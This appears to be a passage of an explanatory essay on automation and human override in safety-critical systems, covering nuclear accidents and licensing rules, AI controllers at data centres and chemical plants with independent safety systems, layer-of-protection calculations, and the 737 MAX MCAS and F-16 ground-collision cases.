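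Engineers call this a *grace period*. The safety analysis assumes that operators do nothing useful during it, although they are free to act, and the plant must remain safe anyway. Designers make the time available far longer than operators should need, rather than estimating how fast people can act and hoping that is fast enough.

Countries differ on how long a reactor's automatic systems must cope before a safety analysis can count on operators to act. Germany has long used 30 minutes. The designers of the EPR, a Franco-German reactor, assumed 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for those elsewhere in the plant. Canadian analysts have traditionally counted on operators after 15 minutes in the control room and 30 outside it. The US norm is 30 minutes, but a plant's owner can use a shorter time if they can justify it.

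The difference between 15 and 30 minutes can matter a great deal. Suppose the time operators need to diagnose a leak and respond is normally distributed, with a mean of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of five. About 27% would need more than 15 minutes, but only about one in 6,000 would need more than 30. The real share above 30 minutes is probably higher, because a crew that has misunderstood the problem may stay wrong for hours.

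A grace period protects the plant if operators do nothing, but not if they do the wrong thing in the first five minutes.

### Three Mile Island: switching off the right response

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and within about eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

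A lamp in the control room went out. It showed only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started pumps that injected emergency cooling water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. The level was rising even though the circuit was losing water, because the remaining water was starting to boil and the steam was pushing water up into the tank. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because the cushion of steam at the top controls the pressure. Within a few minutes they had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the others.

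The leak continued for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor suggested closing a second valve in the same pipe. By then the water no longer covered the whole core, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had correctly started the cooling, and the operators overrode it. They had ample time and full authority but lacked usable evidence, and what they had was contradictory because the pressure was low while the water level was high.

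After this accident, US plants rewrote their procedures so that operators stop emergency injection only when several readings together show that the core has enough cooling. Locking operators out for the first half-hour would have prevented the accident, but it would also stop them from shutting off a pump that had started by mistake. A manual action also ended the leak in this accident.

Regulators also demanded better displays. The newest US rules, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, require the control system to show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, and to show automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. Improving the displays seems the better remedy because it makes correct overrides easier and mistaken ones less likely.

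### Chernobyl: when the button made things worse

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button. The button sent all the control rods into the core, and the reactor exploded within about ten seconds.

During a test, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. A length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, above more than a metre of water. As the rods began to descend, graphite replaced water at the bottom of the core, and the chain reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The absorbing parts needed about 18 seconds to enter the core fully.

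This type of reactor, the RBMK, also produced more power when its cooling water turned to steam. A surge at the bottom boiled more water, which increased the surge.

Staff at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had noticed in 1983 that inserting the rods could briefly add power. The designers knew of this flaw but hadn't corrected it. Experts still disagree about whether the button started the final surge or added to one that had already begun. In either case, the emergency stop was hazardous in that condition, and the standard for factory machines forbids emergency stops that create hazards.

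At Chernobyl, an automatic trip would have driven in the same rods, so removing the operator's role wouldn't have solved the problem. Separate manual and automatic circuits wouldn't have helped either, because the fault was in the rods themselves and not, as at Salem, in a part that the operators could bypass. Designers therefore have to check that a stop works in every condition in which somebody might use it, including those that the operating rules prohibit.

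Engineers later changed the rods in the remaining RBMK reactors, cut the insertion time to about 12 seconds, added a separate set of rods that goes in within 2.5 seconds, and kept more absorbing material in the core.

### What US rules now allow

Some companies want to build small reactors that need few operators or are run remotely. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes concepts in which operators in a central control room oversee several reactors, supervising automation instead of controlling the plant by hand.

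Part 53, an optional US licensing route for such designs, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It puts plants whose safety doesn't depend on people in a separate class, called *self-reliant-mitigation facilities*.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria a plant must meet to count as self-reliant. The plant must satisfy the safety limits without human action, and its risk assessment must show this for the events analysed. No function required for safety may rely on a person. The plant's safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and credible human errors must not be able to disable them. The plant must also maintain its layers of defence without needing important human actions.

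The part of the test about human error is the hardest to meet, judging by Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps worked until operators turned them down. A plant that could cool itself only if its operators did not interfere would probably fail the test.

The NRC (2026), responding to public comments on the rule, explains that its criterion is whether safety relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is". An industry group had proposed that a plant should qualify if it needed no intervention for 72 hours. The NRC rejected this because it wants the plant to reach a safe end state without human intervention, however long that takes.

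Another commenter wanted the rule to list digital software and controls among the features that can qualify a plant. The NRC refused that too, saying the rule is meant to require highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent physical properties or engineered protection against human error. Applicants may still use automation to meet the criteria, but they have to show that the software is robust enough.

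Self-reliant plants still have operators, but they hold a simpler licence with no special medical requirements. The NRC estimated that this licence would save about $2 million per facility. Each plant must have enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, so someone is always responsible for a running reactor.

Operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are, both at self-reliant plants and at plants that rely on people. The draft rule had required this only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other plants might be off-site with no way to shut down the reactor, even though those plants rely on them. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement.

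Part 53 therefore leaves room for remote operation. One operator can be licensed for reactors at different sites if the same company holds the licences for all of them. But a remote shutdown button is only as reliable as its communication link. Losing the link should be tolerable at a self-reliant plant but could be serious at one that needs its operators.

Some automatic changes in power need no operator. Only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* lets a plant adjust its power automatically to follow the grid's demand. An operator, an automatic control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits must be able to reject an unsafe demand immediately.

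In May 2026, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed another licensing route, for reactors that produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. The NRC expects companies to mass-produce these reactors for places such as remote communities and military bases. A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

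### AI at the controls

Part 53 requires applicants to describe which safety functions they assign to people, to automation and to passive or inherent features. These rules don't treat AI separately, but an AI controller would presumably count as automation. The NRC's test of whether safety relies on the operator would also apply to a plant run by AI. In a 2024 joint paper, nuclear regulators from the United States, Britain and Canada advised developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed.

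AI has little control over nuclear reactors so far. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, report that nuclear automation is mostly limited to basic functions and to helping operators make sense of data. They expect AI to take on more, with a person still able to take over. They argue that the essential test of such a system is whether the risk of passing control from the AI to a person, or back, is acceptable.

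Mascherona and colleagues, who work for the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, assume that AI is suitable in principle but rule out full autonomy for nuclear plants. Their scale of automation has five levels. The handover between person and machine matters at level 3, where the two share control, and at level 4, where the machine runs the process and a person supervises.

To find out how a handover could go wrong, they listed the commands and requests that pass between person and machine, then considered what would happen if each came too late, at the wrong moment or not at all. The machine might request help only when the process is already in a critical phase. The person might take over without understanding the state of the plant, start a takeover and not finish it, or hand control back while there are still signs of trouble. The machine might fail to take over from a person who has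 stopped responding.

In 2010, operators at Arkansas Nuclear One didn't properly complete a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control. The reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and the coolant pressure became too high.

Mascherona and colleagues propose applying the British legal test for such risks. Under this test, the designer keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and the remaining risk must be tolerable. They recommend structured takeover procedures, redundancy, clearer displays and training that discourages excessive trust in AI. They haven't yet tried the method on a real plant and suggest automated reactor start-up as a first case.

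Handover is clearly a serious risk, but treating it as the essential criterion seems too strong. Three Mile Island fits Mascherona and colleagues' list, because the operators didn't understand the state of the plant when they took over from a system that was working. At Chernobyl, even a perfect handover would have left the same rods above the core. An AI controller could also be confidently wrong and never request help. Mascherona and colleagues include this possibility among their failures, but better takeover procedures wouldn't fix it.

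The 40 seconds at Arkansas are also far too short for a person to serve as the main protection, since the NRC normally expects 30 minutes for manual protective actions. An AI controller would therefore need a separate, conventional protection system that trips the reactor at fixed limits, whatever the AI or the operator is doing. A bungled handover would then usually end in an unnecessary trip, and the plant would still have to remove the heat from its fuel.

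## AI that runs cooling systems and chemical plants

Some data centres and chemical plants already combine an AI controller with conventional protection. Operators used to make the adjustments themselves and had enough time to do it, so the reason for letting the AI act alone is different from the one for airbags and pacemakers.

### Google's cooling system

A data centre's servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced software that recommended settings for this equipment. Staff decided whether to follow the advice, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

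Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain why Google went further. The operators had told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, Google therefore let the software control the cooling directly at several data centres, in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, receives readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
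2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions with a low confidence estimate and any that would break the operators' safety limits. From the rest, it picks those with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of limits, then carries them out.

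A person approving every cycle would have to do so 288 times a day. Under the new arrangement, the operators are on the loop and can leave AI control whenever they like. The local system then returns to its conventional rules, as it does automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. The changeover is gradual so that the cooling doesn't change suddenly. The cooling keeps running when the AI is turned off, which is essential because servers can overheat within minutes.

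Google reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its past level when the AI took over and about 30% below it nine months later. Other changes at the sites may account for some of that gain. The saving was smaller than the 40% from the advisory software, probably in part because Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this restriction reduces the energy savings.

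### A distillation column in Japan

A mistake in a data centre mostly leads to overheated servers and interrupted services. A chemical plant may hold material that can burn, explode or poison people, so its owner needs stronger evidence before letting AI control the valves.

ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. A distillation column purifies it by boiling a mixture and separating its components by boiling point. Most of the process ran automatically, but operators still adjusted two valves on one column about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the need for fresh steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly cooling the air.

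Ordinary controllers couldn't manage all this at once. The most common kind adjusts a valve based on how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tried *reinforcement learning* instead, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions whose results score well. Doing this on a real column would be dangerous, so the engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI there.

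They then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Yokogawa (2022) reports that they also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that for six months the AI only gave advice, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system.

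The AI set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the two companies agreed on formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control over almost a year, with outside temperatures varying by about 40°C. The 40% refers only to the steam that had maintained the column's liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. All these results come from the vendor or its customer.

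### AI agents at a Saudi gas plant

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, uses the same algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant. Several AI agents jointly control a unit that washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a solution of chemicals called amines. Steam then heats the solution so that it releases the gases and can absorb more. Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so a leak could kill people. (An "agent" here is a trained controller for part of the process, not a chatbot that uses tools.)

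Yokogawa trained and tested the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened much less often. These are again the vendor's figures, and Yokogawa described them as initial results while a detailed evaluation continued.

MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes Aramco's agents as acting autonomously within guardrails that include a human in the loop. If the agents do act autonomously, that person is at most on the loop, able to monitor the agents and intervene but not asked to approve each action.

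Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, is more cautious and has its operators review the AI's recommendations before adjusting anything (Chemical Processing, *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*). Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the system in late 2024. That is well below Yokogawa's 40%, but the processes and baselines differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of removing the operator. Evonik is working on sending the results straight to the control system.

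Honeywell, another maker of control systems, wants AI to handle abnormal situations as well as routine operation. In June 2026 it announced a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, where AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve such situations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). This is a much bigger step than adjusting two valves, because abnormal situations are rare, so there is less data about them, and a wrong action is more likely to do harm.

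### Where the AI's authority ends

Sakura's "key principle" at Yokkaichi was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". A chemical plant normally has two separate systems. The ordinary control system keeps the process on target, and the AI works within this system, under limits that engineers set beforehand. The *safety instrumented system* does nothing while conditions are normal. Perez describes it as a set of sensors, logic and shutdown valves that brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also brings the plant to that state. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems.

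Suppose the AI may set a column's steam valve anywhere between 30% and 60% open. These limits rule out the most obviously bad commands, but a permitted setting could still be dangerous on a day when the cooling water is unusually warm. The safety system therefore cuts off the steam if the pressure reaches 8 bar, regardless of what the AI is doing. This means engineers don't have to predict every mistake the AI could make, but they must know which physical conditions are dangerous and measure them correctly.

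Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the Saudi plant also kept its existing safety and interlock functions intact. (An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, such as starting a pump while its outlet is closed.)

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but doesn't set requirements. Yokkaichi and Fadhili use the second arrangement, which is much easier to justify than the first because engineers can thoroughly test a pressure threshold but not a neural network with thousands of inputs. The difference between optimising a process and protecting it also matters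 under the EU AI Act.

The other document, ISO's TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers the transfer of control, whether people can observe the state of an AI system, and how to react to uncertainty. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on both documents to argue that critical infrastructure should use more autonomous AI only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time.

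### Why a plant has to shut down in order

Switching off the AI at Yokkaichi returns the column to conventional operation, so an operator who only suspects a problem can do it with little disruption. Shutting down the column itself is riskier. Perez points out that refineries and reactors hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for that can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

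Steam heats a typical column at the bottom, and cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. If somebody shut off the cooling water first, the liquid would go on boiling, the vapour would have nowhere to condense and the pressure would rise. The steam and the incoming feed therefore have to stop first, while the cooling continues until the boiling ends. A reactor whose contents give off heat similarly needs cooling after its feed has stopped, because the material already inside keeps reacting. (A category 1 stop on a factory machine is a simpler example of the same idea.)

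The need to shut a plant down in a set order also affects who may stop it. Anyone may stop an escalator, but US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators". When a court halts work because of imminent danger, it must still let people stay if they are needed for a safe and orderly shutdown.

However, the person who first notices the danger may not be a qualified operator. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This division seems reasonable, because a cleaner who smells gas has useful evidence but probably doesn't know which valve to close first. But it only works if the operator takes the cleaner's warning seriously.

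### How many safeguards are enough

Engineers often use *layer-of-protection analysis* to decide whether a plant needs an automatic safety function and how reliable it must be. They estimate how often a hazard would arise and multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails.

Consider a column whose cooling can fail, with figures chosen for illustration. The hazard arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm sounds, but the operator fails to stop the rise in pressure 1 time in 10. The column also has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open, and which fails 1 time in 100. The column then bursts with a frequency of

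0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. That may sound safe enough, but a company with 100 such hazards would expect an accident every century. Suppose its target for each hazard is 2 in a million a year. The existing safeguards fall short by a factor of

0.0001 / 0.000002 = 50.

An automatic function that cuts off the steam at a set pressure would close this gap if it failed at most 1 time in 50. IEC 61511 grades such functions by *safety integrity level*. A 50-fold reduction in risk falls within level 1, the lowest, which covers reductions of 10 to 100 times.

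In this calculation, the AI mainly affects how often the hazard arises. If it upset the column once a year instead of once in ten, accidents would become ten times as frequent and the plant would miss its target, even if every safeguard worked as well as before. Four good years at Yokkaichi can't rule out a large increase, because an AI that caused 0.75 upsets a year on average would still have a 5% chance of causing none in four years. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 a year with the same confidence would take about 30 years without an upset on one column, or one year on 30 similar columns.

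As with a reactor's voting channels, multiplying the failure probabilities is only valid if the safeguards fail independently. If the AI, the alarm and the automatic function shared a pressure sensor that stuck at a normal reading, only the relief valve would still work, because it responds to the pressure itself. The safety system therefore needs its own sensors.

### Why operators rarely count for more than ten

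Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by no more than a factor of ten, which means assuming that the operator fails at least 1 time in 10. A good operator with a clear alarm, a simple task and half an hour to do it may well fail far less often.

One reason is that operators can run out of time, as the operator of the overflowing tank in the first section sometimes did. That operator failed in about 11% of cases overall.

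The equipment also limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. The alarm usually comes through the ordinary control system, and IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction from such a system at a factor of ten unless it meets the standard's requirements for safety systems. An operator can't respond to an alarm that doesn't sound, which is what happened to FirstEnergy's staff in Ohio.

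Operators can also receive more alarms than they can handle. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that the Romanian refinery had more than two million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute. An industry guideline recommends that an operator receive no more than one every ten minutes in steady operation, so the refinery would have needed over 460 operators on duty to meet it. Emerson, which supplied software to fix the problem, says the number fell below 50,000 a month. At that rate, about a dozen operators on duty would be enough to meet the guideline.

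A second operator in the same control room doesn't add another factor of ten, because both have the same displays and may well misunderstand them in the same way. Without the limit, a company could credit its operator with a factor of 500 and meet the target in the example on paper without installing the automatic function.

### Forgetting how to run the plant by hand

The operators at Yokkaichi used to make a round of adjustments every 15 minutes, which gave them about 35,000 rounds of practice a year between them. The AI now makes nearly all of those adjustments. Lackman and Söderlund (2013), in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, warn that people slowly lose the ability to do a task once a machine does it for them.

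The loss matters more at Yokkaichi than at Google. When Google's operators leave AI control, a conventional automatic system takes over. At Yokkaichi, conventional controllers had never managed the column well enough to replace the operators, so someone presumably has to adjust the two valves by hand again.

Lackman and Söderlund, whose evidence comes mainly from nuclear plants, describe two cases in which such abilities mattered. At Vandellós in Spain in 1989, a turbine failure started a fire that destroyed electrical cables and the pipes supplying compressed air to the valves. Staff restored the cooling by turning valves by hand. At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, an electrical fault kept two of four backup generators from starting automatically, and operators connected them manually after 22 minutes. Two selected cases can't show how often operators succeed, but Lackman and Söderlund are probably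 right that accident records make operators look worse than they are, because people seldom report an accident that somebody prevented early on.

Companies reply that experienced operators are retiring anyway and are hard to replace. Honeywell says its agents let less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This helps while the agents work, but if they fail, the staff who have to take over are less able to do so than veterans would be.

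Safety depends only partly on operators' skill, because the automatic safety function works without it. If nobody can steady the column by hand, the column shuts down and the company loses some production. But the safety calculation for the column also includes a tenfold reduction in accidents from the operator's response. If lack of practice raised the operator's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, accidents would be five times as frequent as the target allows, even with the automatic function installed. Restarting the plant also takes skill.

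Lackman and Söderlund recommend analysing how any change in the level of automation would affect operators' skills in the long term before making it. Where a function has to be fully automatic, they recommend simulator training. The simulator that trained the AI could presumably also train people. They also cite an experiment in which 20 engineering students ran a simulated nuclear control room and understood the situation better when they had to take part in decisions than when the system was fully automatic. This is weak evidence about professionals, but it supports Evonik's arrangement over one in which operators only watch.

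A plant could also switch the AI off for an occasional shift, with the safety system still active, and time how long the operators take to steady the process. The plant would use more steam that day, but its managers would learn whether the operators can still run it by hand.

### Triton and attacks on safety controllers

Layer-of-protection analysis accounts for safeguards that fail by chance, but not for people who disable them on purpose. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its makers designed it to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, the investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

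An attacker can defeat several layers at once and choose when to do it. In the column example, an attacker who disabled the automatic function, silenced the alarm and caused the hazard would leave only the relief valve to prevent a burst. The chance of a burst in that attack would be 1 in 100, and the target of 2 in a million a year would have little relevance.

Triton is a good reason not to rely on software for every layer of protection, but plants still need safety controllers. Without the automatic function, ordinary faults alone would burst the column 50 times as often as the target allows. Keeping a mechanical relief valve helps because it has no program to alter. Keeping the safety controllers off the network that the AI uses also helps. The AI may need to read the safety system's status, but it doesn't need to change the settings. If it could change them, a single faulty or compromised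 agent could create the hazard and remove the protection against it.

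## Aircraft that overrule pilots and pilots who overrule aircraft

A chemical plant's safety system can shut the process down whatever the AI or the operator is doing, but an aircraft can't be safely shut down until it is on the ground. When a pilot and an automatic system give the controls opposite commands, one of them has to prevail, and designers disagree about which.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts how Airbus and Boeing limit what pilots can do. Airbus sets hard limits, which in normal operation prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft or overstressing its structure. Boeing sets soft limits, which trigger warnings but let pilots override them. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the company applies it consistently in design and training, and both makers' safety records support this view. Boeing built the 737 MAX, even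 though its approach gives pilots final authority.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. They tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing countered the tendency with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigator, describes how the original version worked:

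1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold.
2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. Once the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on their control wheels.
5. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

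The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the last step could repeat for as long as the flaps stayed up.

Suppose each push moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2. After four rounds the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position, even though the pilot responded each time. The pilot can hold the nose up by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. But the stabiliser is larger and more powerful, so eventually the elevator can't compensate.

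On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, because pilots may well be pulling back in the conditions MCAS was meant to correct.

### An override that also disabled the pilots' switches

Pilots could disconnect MCAS with two cutout switches between their seats. These cut off the motor that moves the stabiliser, so they also disabled the switches on the control wheels. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by hand, turning a large wheel beside their knees that pulls cables running to the tail. On the previous 737, one of the two cutout switches stopped only the automatic commands.

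Turning the trim wheel is hard when the stabiliser is far out of position and the aircraft is fast. The pilot is pulling on the column to keep the nose up, and the raised elevator puts a load on the stabiliser that resists the wheel. The load grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is almost twice as large at 340 knots as at 250. Letting go of the column for a moment relieves the load, but then the nose drops, which is dangerous close to the ground.

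The cutout switches were therefore a good override if the crew used them early. After several pushes they were much less useful, unless the crew first brought the stabiliser back with the electric switches.

### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly after take-off. The crew countered the pushes, then noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain cut power to its motor with the cutout switches. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

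After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The aircraft took off the next morning with the same fault and a different crew. These pilots also countered the pushes, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This stopped the pushes, because MCAS doesn't work with the flaps out. The crew apparently didn't realise they had found another override, and they retracted the flaps. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

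Within days, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an order in which it described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the reading from the right one. After the system had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. But the stabiliser was still out of position, the engines were near take-off power, and the first officer couldn't move the stabiliser with the manual wheel.

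About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the electric switches, so the crew had presumably turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian crew had better information about the fault than either Lion Air crew and used the correct switches, so it would be misleading to blame their crash on a failure to use the override.

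### The assumption that pilots would respond at once

Shneiderman, who counts MCAS as excessive automation, attributes the disaster partly to designers who believed that their system could not fail. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing did consider that MCAS might activate by mistake, and had pilots try it in a simulator. Boeing was too confident in the human override. It rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and act immediately.

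In practice, "immediate" meant about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would have moved it about 1 degree of the 2.5 degrees in a full activation. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

The simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it was in flight. Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement but left out the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert had its own checklist, and none identified MCAS. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while pulling on the column.

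Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so other aircraft may depend on similar assumptions. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could trigger when they estimate how pilots will respond to it.

The redesigned MCAS uses both sensors. Shepardson (2019) reported from a congressional hearing that it cannot operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on one of the crashed aircraft and 59 degrees on the other, so this rule would have kept MCAS off on both. Boeing also limited the system so that pilots can always counter it with the column alone, and pilots now train for the failure in a simulator. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

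Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, whereas a reactor with four channels can outvote a bad one. Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it, so it is reasonable to switch it off when they disagree.

### Wrong, strong and silent

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe automation as dangerous when it is wrong, strong and silent at once. It is wrong when its inputs or assumptions don't match the real situation, strong when it has the authority to act on them anyway and is hard to redirect, and silent when it gives people little sign of what it is doing or will do next. Pilots then discover the problem from its effects, often late, and have to find the cause while already struggling to control the aircraft.

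MCAS closely fits this description of automation that is wrong, strong and silent. It acted on data from a bad sensor, and its control of the stabiliser made it strong. It was silent in the sense that the crews, in cockpits full of alarms, had to infer the most important fact, that software was moving the stabiliser. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and Shneiderman notes that the company left the system out of the user manual.

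The description fits the loss of Air France Flight 447 less well. In 2009, ice on the Airbus A330's speed sensors caused inconsistent readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft also lost its hard protection against stalling, which depends on reliable airspeed readings. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, despite repeated voice warnings. Kahn and colleagues blame both the crew's errors and a rapid succession of alerts that made the situation very hard to recognise.

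The automation on Flight 447 stopped working at a difficult moment and left control to pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude. Clearer displays and more practice might have helped them. Making automation weaker and easier to switch off would have helped against MCAS, but not this crew, because the automation on Flight 447 didn't override its pilots.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

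The US Air Force's F-16 has a system that takes control from the pilot far more violently than MCAS did, and pilots mostly welcome it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

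The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system they found intrusive, and it could then no longer protect them. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which the pull-up still works.

A simplified calculation shows how late that is. Gravity uses up about 1g of the 5g pull, which leaves 4g to bend the flight path upwards. An aircraft with speed v in a dive of angle θ then loses a height of about

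h = v² / (4g) × (1 − cos θ).

At 300 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, this is 670 metres. If rolling level and building up the pull take another 1.5 seconds, the aircraft drops a further 320 metres, so the system has to start at 990 metres, plus a safety margin. From 990 metres, an aircraft that kept diving would hit the ground in under five seconds.

The system could instead warn the pilot and leave the recovery to them. If the pilot needed five seconds to respond, the warning would have to sound at about 2,050 metres. It would then go off during many dives that pilots intended and could safely complete, and they would learn to ignore it. An automatic system can wait longer because it doesn't need those five seconds.

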